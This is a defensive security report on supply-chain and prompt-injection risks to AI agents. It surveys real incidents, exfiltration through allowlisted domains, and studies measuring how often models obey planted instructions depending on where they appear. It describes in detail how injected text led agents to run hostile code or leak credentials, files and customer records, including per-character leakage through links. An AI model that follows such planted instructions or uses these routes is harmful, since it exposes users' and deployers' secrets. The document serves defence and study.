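1. The agent runs an install command. The command reads the project's manifest, a file that lists its direct dependencies, and finds a request for version 2 of invoice-pdf or any compatible later release.
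2. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, asks the registry for the newest release that fits. It does the same for page-layout and font-cache, using version ranges that other projects' maintainers chose.
3. It downloads all three packages. The company's proxy sees only connections to the registry, which is on the allowlist.
4. The package manager runs font-cache's install script with the agent's permissions. The script can read any file or access key that the agent can.
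5. A test fails with a warning from font-cache, so the agent opens that package's README to find out why.

| What arrived | Who could have written it | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manifest | The company's staff, or an agent working for them | It names the wrong package |
| invoice-pdf | Its maintainers, or anyone who holds their publishing credentials | Text and code |
| The version range for font-cache | The maintainers of page-layout | It admits a hostile new release |
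| font-cache's install script | Its maintainers, a thief with their credentials, or someone who tampered with the build | Code |
| font-cache's README | The same people, and any outsider whose edit a maintainer accepted | Text |

Nobody at the company chose font-cache, and the maintainers of invoice-pdf may not know it exists. If invoice-pdf had five dependencies and each of those had five more, the command would install 31 packages. With two people able to publish each one, up to 62 accounts could change what the agent reads and runs. (These numbers are also invented, but the multiplication is how real projects end up with so many suppliers.)

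Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to North Korea. The attackers published useful-looking packages and hid the malware in those packages' dependencies. In February 2026, one of the malicious dependencies entered a cryptocurrency trading agent through a code change that Anthropic's Claude Opus had reportedly co-written.

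### Instruction files and tool servers

A coding agent's software may look in a repository for a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules` and load it as standing instructions for the project, which gives the file more weight than a README. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that these files give attackers a lasting way to shape an agent's behaviour.

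Repositories can also contain shell commands in their settings for hooks and local tool servers, so one malicious hook could affect everyone who copies the repository. A reviewer might skim past such a file because it looks like configuration, but it can do as much damage as an install script.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant. If a user opened a hostile project and clicked to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The user had approved the whole project, probably without opening those files.

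A tool server can do harm through the text it gives the model and through the code it runs. An agent's software shows the model a description of each tool, so the server's author can put instructions in front of the model before anyone has used the tool. The server is also a program, and a malicious one can misuse whatever access the deployer has given it.

In February 2026, the security company Socket found a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE that used software packages to plant instructions for AI coding assistants. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) lists 19 malicious packages, many with names that resembled well-known ones. Once installed, their code could add a tool server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three tools that looked harmless, but each contained instructions to collect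 passwords and keys. A team that removed the package would also have had to check its agents' settings for the server.

### Seven cases

The table gives the time between a hostile release and its replacement or removal, where there was one.

| Case | Date | Time available | Scale | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | About 31 hours | One release; its hostile code failed to run | New release, credentials replaced |
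| Shai-Hulud worm, first wave | September 2025 | Varied by package | Over 500 packages | GitHub removed the packages |
| postmark-mcp tool server | September 2025 | Probably about six days | 1,643 downloads, including clean versions | Its developer deleted it; users had to uninstall their copies |
| Shai-Hulud worm, second wave | November 2025 | About 5 hours for PostHog, up to 11 for Postman | 796 packages | Packages removed, credentials revoked |
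| Cline command-line tool | February 2026 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | New release, stolen token revoked |
| Snowflake Cortex agent | March 2026 | No release involved | A researchers' report | Snowflake fixed the agent |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | October 2026 | About 11 hours | Two versions, on Windows and macOS | New release |

The Amazon Q attacker got hostile code into an official product. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token with excessive permissions, which let an outsider commit code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's automated build then included the code in version 1.84.0. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* shows that the code was meant to start Amazon's assistant with planted instructions and every tool approved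 in advance. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running.

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that copies itself. When someone installed an infected package, it searched the machine for credentials and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that person's own packages. An AI agent that ran the install command would have exposed every key within its reach, though the worm didn't need an agent to work. GitHub first heard of the worm on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports that in the second wave, the infected packages had over 20 million weekly downloads combined and the worm took data from at least 500 GitHub users.

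Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* explains how this second wave reached Postman, which makes tools for software developers. One Postman project had no lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. An automated build therefore picked up infected packages from another project, AsyncAPI, about five hours after attackers had compromised them. The worm found a publishing token in that build and released three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages within 15 minutes. Chehab says these were available for about six hours, but his timeline shows npm removing the last of them nearly 11 hours after the build.

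The attackers stole their first credential at PostHog, an analytics software company, six days before the hostile release, according to ilert's *Posthog*, a summary of the company's post-mortem. Removing the packages from npm didn't protect people who had already installed them. The post-mortem by Trigger.dev, another affected company, describes an attacker who watched an engineer's activity and then spent ten minutes destroying things on 25 November, the day after the second wave.

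The postmark-mcp server let agents send email through a service called Postmark, which had nothing to do with the server. Someone had copied the company's genuine code and published it on npm under the same name. Koi, the security company that found it, says that 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to the developer. The server still sent the emails agents asked it to send, so the attack didn't require fooling the agent.

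ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the hostile version to 17 September. These dates suggest that, contrary to Koi's account, the tool had not earned its users' trust over a long period. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were using it, assuming that it had 1,500 downloads a week and that a fifth of those who downloaded it were actively using it. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total. At Koi's weekly rate, the package would have reached that total after about eight days on npm, with the hostile version available for six of them.

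*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains why one of Cline's publishing tokens still worked after the maintainers had removed their issue-sorting agent. They had deleted the wrong token, and the page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. The hostile release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and begun testing old credentials directly to confirm they no longer work.

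Willison relays a finding from the security company PromptArmor about Cortex, Snowflake's AI agent. A user asked Cortex to review a GitHub repository whose README ended with planted instructions, and Cortex ran a command that downloaded and executed outside code. It didn't ask for approval because that type of command was on its safe list, and the check missed that this command would start other programs. The outside code could run only after the model followed the planted instructions. A second check, on what the command could do, might have stopped the attack after the first had failed.

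In the most recent case, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a distributor, Cursor's marketplace, offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on 29 October 2026. An Anthropic staff member said the copies on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) says the extension installed a key for remote access and sent out details of the machine. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, adds that it tried to open a remote connection. A company that had approved Anthropic as a publisher would also have needed to check who distributed the extension.

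### What each remedy guarantees

**Version pinning** means naming an exact version of each package. A lockfile also pins indirect dependencies and stores a hash of each package, so the package manager can refuse a file that has changed. This guarantees that the agent installs the same content every time, even if that content is malicious. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 would have kept the hostile line indefinitely. But pinning would have protected Postman's build if someone had written the lockfile before the attack.

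In its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told companies to pin their packages to known safe releases from before 16 September. Choosing a release from before that date wouldn't have been enough on its own, because GitHub had learned of the worm behind the compromise two days earlier.

**Signed build provenance** is a record that links a package to the source code and automated process that produced it. It helps against someone who steals a token and publishes from somewhere else, as in the Cline case. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs advising users to notice when a package that normally has this record suddenly lacks it.

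Provenance doesn't show what the builder intended. The malicious Amazon Q code was in the official repository and went through the official build, so a record of its origin would have been accurate. Postmark-mcp's developer could have signed his own package, and the signature would have been genuine. An attacker who gets inside the build, as Khan showed was possible at Cline, may also obtain a valid record. GitHub has since stopped less trusted processes from changing the shared files that made the build at Cline vulnerable.

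The system that issues or checks these records can also have faults. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in the npm feature that lets a project publish from a named build process without a stored token.

**An internal mirror** is the company's own collection of packages. If staff approve each addition, the company can take the public registry off the agent's allowlist, and the agent can install only approved packages. But some mirrors copy every new release automatically, including hostile versions, and may keep these after npm has deleted the originals. This is why CISA told companies to search their stored copies.

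**Disabling install scripts** stops a package's code from running merely because someone installed it. This would have neutralised the hostile Cline release and blocked the second Shai-Hulud wave, which started from an install script. GitHub announced in June 2026 that version 12 of npm would disable these scripts by default. Some popular packages need them, so users can approve individual scripts.

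Code can still run later, when a program uses the package. The hostile line in postmark-mcp ran each time an agent sent an email, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes a SANDWORM_MODE package that ran when a program loaded it. The setting also doesn't remove any text, so font-cache's README would reach the software company's agent unchanged.

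Reviewing instruction files guarantees only that a person has read one version of them, so the review soon loses its value if the agent can edit the files afterwards. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking the agent from changing its own configuration, even with a user's approval, and requiring people to make any changes by hand. The review should cover hooks and tool-server settings as well as the files written in ordinary English.

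An allowlist won't cover every file an agent comes across. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. A company could reduce this risk by giving the agent access only to the project folder.

### How a three-day wait would have fared

A package manager can block any release younger than a set age, which gives other people time to find problems. Suppose the software company had set the limit at 72 hours for all packages, including indirect dependencies, and for its editor extensions.

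| Hostile release | Time available | Result of a 72-hour wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PostHog packages | 5 hours | Avoided |
| Cline command-line tool | 8 hours | Avoided |
| Postman packages | Up to 11 hours | Avoided |
| Claude Code extension | 11 hours | Avoided |
| Amazon Q extension | 31 hours | Avoided |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Probably about 6 days | Installed after day 3 |

Even a 32-hour wait would have avoided the first five. A seven-day wait might also have caught postmark-mcp, though the six-day figure is only an estimate. No waiting period would have stopped the Snowflake attack, because the user sent the agent directly to the repository and there was no release to delay.

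These results probably overstate the benefit of waiting. Attacks caught within hours are the ones with short, well-documented windows, and the table can't include hostile packages that nobody has found yet. PromptMink lasted seven months and went through more than 300 versions. SANDWORM_MODE stole credentials immediately but delayed its second stage on programmers' machines for 48 to 96 hours, so someone who tested a package by watching it for three days could have missed that stage.

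Waiting also works only if someone checks the code in the meantime. The hostile Amazon Q code was in a public repository for four days before its release, and nobody removed it until more than a day after the release. Waiting is more likely to work for npm packages, because GitHub and several security companies scan new releases whether or not any customer has installed them.

A deployer that delays new package versions has to check which installs the delay covers. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default before suggesting a new version. That doesn't affect an agent that runs its own install command, so the delay also has to be set in the package manager. PostHog added such a setting after its incident, and Postman said it planned to.

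Delaying every update would also delay fixes for known security flaws, so Dependabot exempts security updates. The software company needs a similar exception, but only a person should be able to grant it. Otherwise an attacker could claim in a malicious release's README that it is an urgent fix, and the agent might grant the exception itself.

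## Approved destinations as routes for stolen data

Links 1 to 4 concern what reaches an agent. If one of them fails and the agent follows a stranger's instructions, a restriction on where it can send data may still limit the damage. The agent might open a customer's record and try to send it out, but the network blocks every destination that isn't on the allowlist.

### The case for limiting destinations

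NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers control of outgoing connections mandatory for coding agents. It argues that blocking arbitrary sites prevents an attacker from stealing data or opening a remote shell (a way to run commands on the agent's machine) "without additional exploits". An attacker who knows of a second flaw, such as the hostname error that Guan disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox, might still get data out, but needing two flaws instead of one makes the attack harder.

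The team also recommends limiting which DNS servers the agent can use. If a program looks up a made-up name under an attacker's domain, the lookup normally reaches the attacker's server, so the name can carry data out even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) explains that a filter that reads outgoing messages has to recognise the secret, and a model can encode the secret so that the filter misses it. Encoding doesn't help the attacker get past a destination check, because the check ignores the message's contents. The paper acknowledges that restricting destinations makes an agent less useful if its job requires open access to the web.

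Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code what looked like a routine task. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable protection was to block the outgoing request and keep the credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

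*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically, with an agent that ran on a small open model and automatically previewed web pages. Over 480 runs, instructions hidden in the pages made the agent send out private data about 89 percent of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks. Domain allowlists and checks on redirects worked considerably better than changes to the prompt. However, the stolen data went to the attacker's own server, which no deployer would have approved, whereas an attacker who knows the allowlist will look for a way to send data through a destination on it.

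### One unsafe entry is enough

Limiting where an agent can send data stops theft only if no attacker can receive data at any approved destination. Vardanyan assumes this when he writes that an allowlist prevents an agent from sending data to third parties.

The condition is harder to meet than the corresponding one for reading. An attacker who wants the agent to read something has to plant it where the agent will look, but once the agent is following the attacker's instructions, those instructions can name the destination. A single unsafe entry in a list of 71 is therefore enough for the attacker to extract data.

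A long list is therefore risky even if the agent rarely uses most of it. Deployers who use one list for both purposes also tend to approve sites based on what the agent can read there. The software company added github.com so that its agent could read bug reports and release notes, but that entry also lets the agent connect to a site where anyone can publish.

### Addresses for rent: the Codex preset

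Some companies let customers run their own servers under the company's domain. In *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes searching the 71 domains in Codex's "Common dependencies" preset for one where an attacker could read logs or run a server. He picked azure.com, the domain of Microsoft's cloud service. Any Azure customer can rent a machine and give it a name ending in cloudapp.azure.com, and Codex's filter accepted such names.

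Rehberger planted instructions in a GitHub issue and had Codex investigate it. The agent downloaded and ran a program that connected to a machine he had rented, which gave him remote control of the agent's environment. From there, an attacker could have taken the source code and any passwords stored in the environment's settings.

He reported the problem on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. OpenAI's documentation promises to update the preset based on feedback, but azure.com was still on the list in May 2026. In September 2026, *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of the same page, also listed azure.com and the same 70 other domains.

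The entry alone doesn't prove that the route still works, because OpenAI could have changed how the filter matches names. A security team that knew only the exact-host rule in Codex's local version would have misjudged how the cloud preset worked when Rehberger examined it. A team can check whether the route still works by renting a machine on Azure and testing whether the agent can reach it.

Rehberger recommends that deployers write their own list of exact domains. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the same advice for Amazon's cloud, where an entry for `*.amazonaws.com` also allows storage that an attacker can rent. An exact hostname is much safer, though attackers can still hijack an abandoned one.

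Removing azure.com alone wouldn't make the preset safe, because the preset also includes github.com, google.com and npm's domains, all of which PromptArmor warns about. GitHub's firewall for Copilot may have a similar problem. GitHub says that limiting internet access helps manage the risk of data theft, and it turns on a recommended allowlist by default. That list includes the Azure and Amazon container registries, where cloud customers store packaged software. A deployer should check whether the entries cover every customer's registry or only those the agent needs.

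### Uploads to someone else's account: Claude Cowork

An attacker can steal data without running a server if an approved service accepts uploads to the attacker's account. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own network limits. Those limits have to allow api.anthropic.com because the product can't work without it. The same address also offers the Files API, which stores files in the account whose API key is sent with the request.

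PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. PromptArmor gave Cowork a folder of confidential property records and a document that contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key. The agent uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, to leak customer records the same way.

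Anthropic already knew about the weakness because Rehberger had reported it in Claude's code tool on 25 October 2025, less than three months earlier. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed that report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that it shouldn't have. The tool's default network setting was called "Package managers only", so users couldn't tell from the name that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API. A single upload could be up to 30 MB.

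After PromptArmor's disclosure, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic later described the fix as a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts API requests and passes on only those carrying the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put it inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

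Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since approving a domain approves everything the agent can do there. Reviewing what each entry lets the agent do is better than asking whether each company is reputable. Anthropic could block this route for stolen data because it controlled both the product and the API and knew which token to expect. A deployer who wants the same protection for another company's service needs a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and recognise the deployer's own credentials.

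### Public forms, logs and repositories

Other approved sites accept data without a key. Willison discusses two examples that PromptArmor found in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In the first, the browser in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, had webhook.site on its default allowlist. That site gives visitors an address and shows them every request sent to it, so attackers can use it to receive stolen data as easily as developers can use it to test software.

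The second was in Superhuman, an email application that allowed images to load from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same host and can save answers included in a web address. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Superhuman's assistant put text from other emails into such an address. Loading the address as an image then submitted the text to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the problem.

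Limiting the agent to GET requests wouldn't have prevented this theft, because loading the image is a GET request. The limit is more useful against another risk PromptArmor warns about, that planted instructions could make an agent publish private data as an npm package or in a public GitHub repository. Publishing normally needs a request type that Codex's stricter setting blocks.

### Redirects and link previews

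Many sites use redirects, which tell a browser or program to continue at another address, and that address may not be on the allowlist. If a tool checks only the first address, an attacker may be able to use an approved site's redirect to send the agent, and any data in the address, to their own server.

To stop redirects from bypassing the allowlist, the deployer has to check every address in the chain. A proxy usually does this automatically, since the program has to make a new connection for each redirect. But the proxy can't check a request made by the approved service itself. In EchoLeak, for example, an approved Microsoft Teams service passed the stolen data on to the attacker.

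PromptArmor found that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may leak data when they preview a link in an agent's message. The agent sends its message to an approved app, the app fetches the link, and any private data in the link reaches the attacker before anyone clicks it. An allowlist on the agent's machine doesn't cover the app's request.

Even the user's own inbox can be an unsafe destination. In May 2026, Willison wrote about Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening an email could send data to an attacker. That data could include links that let anyone download the user's files. A deployer can reduce this risk by turning off link previews and outside images wherever people read the agent's messages.

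### Checking the exact address

OpenAI considered allowing ChatGPT to open links only on well-known sites. In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell give redirects as one reason such a restriction isn't enough. They also worry that a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would start clicking through them without thinking.

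OpenAI instead checks the full web address. It has a crawler that records public pages much as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT can open it. If not, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows a warning and lets the user decide.

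Suppose planted instructions tell ChatGPT to add the user's email address to the end of a link and open it. The crawler almost certainly hasn't recorded the resulting address, because nobody had a reason to publish it. ChatGPT therefore won't open the link automatically, even if it points to a Google site. A domain list that included docs.google.com would allow the request if the link pointed there, as it did in Superhuman's case. The exact-address check is stronger because it doesn't depend on who runs the site or who can host content there.

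The check protects only against data leaking through the web address, and doesn't judge a site's reputation. OpenAI states that it doesn't guarantee that "the content of a web page is trustworthy", that a page contains no harmful instructions, or that "browsing is safe in every possible sense". The check also wouldn't stop an upload like the one from Cowork, where the stolen data was in the file and the address was harmless.

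Rehberger first reported leaks of this kind to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new check "a significant improvement" but doesn't consider the problem solved. An attacker can still learn something from which public pages an agent opens. If the attacker's site has N pages in the index, each visit can reveal up to log₂ N bits. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each visit can reveal one character, or about 5.2 bits.

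At that rate, stealing as much data as the Files API accepted in a single upload would take about 46 million visits. The check therefore protects large files very well, but stealing a short password might take only a dozen visits. Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, so that the attacker can't keep reusing the same 36 pages.

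He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will use the check, since an earlier version was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the protection covers ChatGPT and pages opened in the Atlas browser and Deep Research.

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude, but with a larger loophole. Willison explains that Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. His site could create new permitted links during the attack, while an attacker targeting ChatGPT has to get pages into OpenAI's index beforehand. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links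 on the pages it opened.

Deployers can also limit how much data leaves through permitted addresses. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of models secretly trained to leak information, recommends combining an allowlist with limits on the volume of data and on random-looking text in web addresses. These limits need to cover a whole session, because an attack can split the data across several requests. When Lan and colleagues tested this, their measure of leakage in a single request fell by 73 percent, and simple filters missed the theft.

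### Lockdown Mode and cached pages

OpenAI has a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people with sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker can't learn anything even from which page ChatGPT opens, because the visit never reaches the attacker's server.

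This protection takes away a lot of functionality. Search results may be out of date or missing, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads among the disabled features. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. Planted instructions can also still reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer.

Stolen data can also leave through connected apps. In workspaces that a company manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off all of these apps, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. This applies even to trusted apps, since a calendar or document service could still share what the agent writes with someone outside the company.

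### A test for each entry

PromptArmor suggests several questions to ask before approving a domain. For data theft, most of them amount to asking whether a stranger can get an address, an account or a log there. A stranger could get an address on Azure, use their own account with Anthropic's API, and get a log on webhook.site. A deployer also needs to ask whether the service will forward a request or fetch a link, because either would let the stranger receive the data somewhere else.

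The software company could apply the test to its six sources:

| Approved source | What a stranger can get there | How the company could prevent a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's documentation site | Nothing, if only the vendor controls it | Give the agent saved copies and delete the entry |
| github.com | An account and public repositories | Accept only the company's credentials and named repositories |
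| Package registry | An account that can publish packages | Use an internal mirror |
| Company wiki | Nothing, unless it has guest accounts or public pages | Turn off both, along with outside images |
| Shared drive | A file, if the agent can share it outside the company | Remove the agent's permission to share files |
| Support ticket queue | A ticket and the agent's reply | Give the agent only that customer's records |

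An attacker could use GitHub, the registry or the ticket queue to get stolen data out. The first two have fairly conventional fixes, but the company can't block replies to customers without ending the service. A customer could plant instructions in a ticket asking for someone else's records, and the agent would send those records to an approved destination.

The company could instead have ordinary software identify the customer from their login and load only that customer's records before the agent reads the ticket. The agent could still send a wrong or foolish reply, but it would have no other customer's data to include.

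## How agents respond to text in familiar places

A short allowlist reduces how often an agent reads hostile text. The risk also depends on how often the agent obeys that text, and this rate could be higher on approved sources. A programmer will follow a setup step in a project's manual that they would ignore in a stranger's comment. If agents do the same, an attacker who gets text into a manual is more likely to succeed, and the allowlist protects less than the drop in exposure suggests.

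### The same text in different places

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested this by moving identical planted instructions around an agent's environment. They built one set of tasks for coding, one for tools such as email and banking, and one for office work across several applications. The three sets contained 30 ordinary tasks and 36 places where an attacker could put text, such as a README, a calendar entry or a chat message. The researchers wrote 24 goals for the attacker and tested eight models, though GPT-4o did only the tool tasks.

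A script checked whether each attack achieved its goal. The main results count an attempt only if the agent read the planted text, because a file the agent never opened would otherwise look safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, opened the README and the to-do file in under 5 percent of its coding runs.

The clearest differences came from GPT-5.4 on the coding tasks. It followed planted instructions in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instructions in a code or data file. These are its success rates, in percent:

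| Attacker's goal | README | To-do file | Code file | Data file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List every project file and save the list | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add an insecure database query | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write code that favours some applicants by group | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Redefine an administrator command so that it deletes files | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
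| Delete the account file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch a hostile page and obey it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two goals account for the whole difference. For the other five, the average is between 2 and 3 percent in both kinds of file. A README seems to make GPT-5.4 more likely to do something that could plausibly be part of the project, but no more likely to delete an account file. This is still a serious problem, because an insecure query in a company's code could later let outsiders read its database.

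The wording of the tasks may also have contributed. Every coding task began by telling the agent to look over the project, including any setup instructions and documentation, which gave the agent some reason to act on what it read there.

Guo and colleagues also put the text in a tool's description, which the tool server's author normally writes. GPT-5.4 then obeyed it at least 67 percent of the time for six of the seven goals. The model always redefined the administrator command when the instruction was in a tool description, but never when the instruction was in a README. For this model at least, approving a tool server was much riskier than approving a website.

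In the office tasks, the places a company would probably trust most weren't the most dangerous. GPT-5.4 passed along a phishing notice 23 percent of the time when it was in a GitHub review comment, 17 percent in a Slack message, 9 percent on a wiki page and never in a Jira ticket. Thirteen of the 20 figures for the office tasks were zero. When the researchers ran one office task 1,440 times, the uncertainty ranges for Slack, GitHub and the wiki overlapped, so the order of those three may be due to chance.

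The breakdown by place for the tool tasks comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It followed instructions in web pages and reviews 55 to 64 percent of the time, but those in emails only 19 to 36 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to instructions in shared documents and calendar entries. Switching models may therefore change which of a company's approved sources is the most dangerous.

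GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models rarely obeyed the text, wherever it was placed. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.6 obeyed it 0.6 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 never did. Newer models didn't always resist better. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, obeyed it 14.4 percent of the time, slightly more than the older GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it 67 percent of the time. The most resistant models obeyed the text too rarely for the study to show whether placement still matters for them.

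When an attack failed, the agent usually ignored it. In the tool tasks, GPT-4o ignored 81.3 percent of the failed injections, refused 0.7 percent, and tried but failed to obey the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored about two-thirds and refused a third. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long terminal tasks, and none refused in more than 1 percent of attacked runs. A deployer therefore can't conclude that approved sources are clean just because the agent has never reported an attack.

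Guo and colleagues didn't test allowlists or tell any agent that a source was trusted. They infer trust from the agents' behaviour and acknowledge that they didn't measure anything inside the models that corresponds to it.

### Telling an agent that a source is trusted

A more direct experiment would give an agent the same planted instructions twice, once with a note saying that the company had approved the source. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine sets of injection tests and found that two, AgentDojo and IPIArena, don't specify whether the planted text comes from a trusted source. They name DualView (2026) as the first to focus on this. It studies attacks that spread hostile text into trusted sources.

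Experiments on related questions suggest that the effect of such a note would depend on the model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer attributed to a source, and varied the source's stated reliability. When this rose from 20 to 90 percent, the measured influence of the wrong answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent for Gemma and from 2.6 to 20.3 percent for Claude. The influence barely changed for GPT and Qwen.

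*TrustMI* (2026) gives some evidence that trust also affects how models respond to injections. It adjusted a pattern of internal activity linked to trust in one Qwen model, which changed how the model responded to a planted request to send money to an unauthorised account. It is not known whether a note about an approved source would shift the same pattern.

The influence of trusted material also depends on where the deployer puts it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged other agents' work after reading a misleading hint from a supposed expert. The hint had 77 percent of its maximum possible effect in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, but 43 percent in one of the agent's earlier messages. A company that pastes wiki pages into the system prompt so that its agent always has them may be letting whoever edits those pages put text where it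 influences the agent most.

Warnings to distrust outside text have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues tested a set of attacks chosen because they often worked. Explicit instructions against injection cut the average success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, and marking each piece of text with its type, such as file content, cut it by 32.5 percentage points. But *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) reports that warnings had no measurable effect when attackers corrupted the facts in a database. The models acknowledged the warning, then accepted the false data without checking it. Warnings may work better against commands, which a model can recognise from the text alone, than against false facts.

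Telling the agent which source should settle a question helps only partly. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 test cases in which the user's request named the deciding source or procedure. In one, the authorised refund in the order record was $899.99, but the buyer's evidence put it at $1,074.99. With no added defence, attacks succeeded 17.0 percent of the time on average across five models, none of them among the newest. Restricting which tools the agent could use lowered the average only to 15.4 percent, because the agent still needed the refund tool and the attack changed only the amount.

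Zhang and colleagues treat a source's authority as specific to a particular decision. This fits an allowlist better than a single "trusted" label. For example, the software company's vendor can decide which settings its product accepts, but its manual has no authority over what the agent does with customer records.

### Safeguards that stop at approved sources

An injection may succeed more often on an approved source even if the model treats approved and unapproved text alike, because the deployer has removed other protections there. Some defences track where text came from and stop untrusted text from influencing sensitive actions. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can write to a trusted source may evade these restrictions. For example, a defence might block an instruction in an outsider's email but allow the same instruction from a colleague's stolen account.

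A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Rehberger took a real security skill from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible characters. A user who installed this version would see nothing wrong, but Claude would receive the hidden text as part of a resource the user had accepted. Software could strip invisible characters from every skill before loading it, regardless of who published it.

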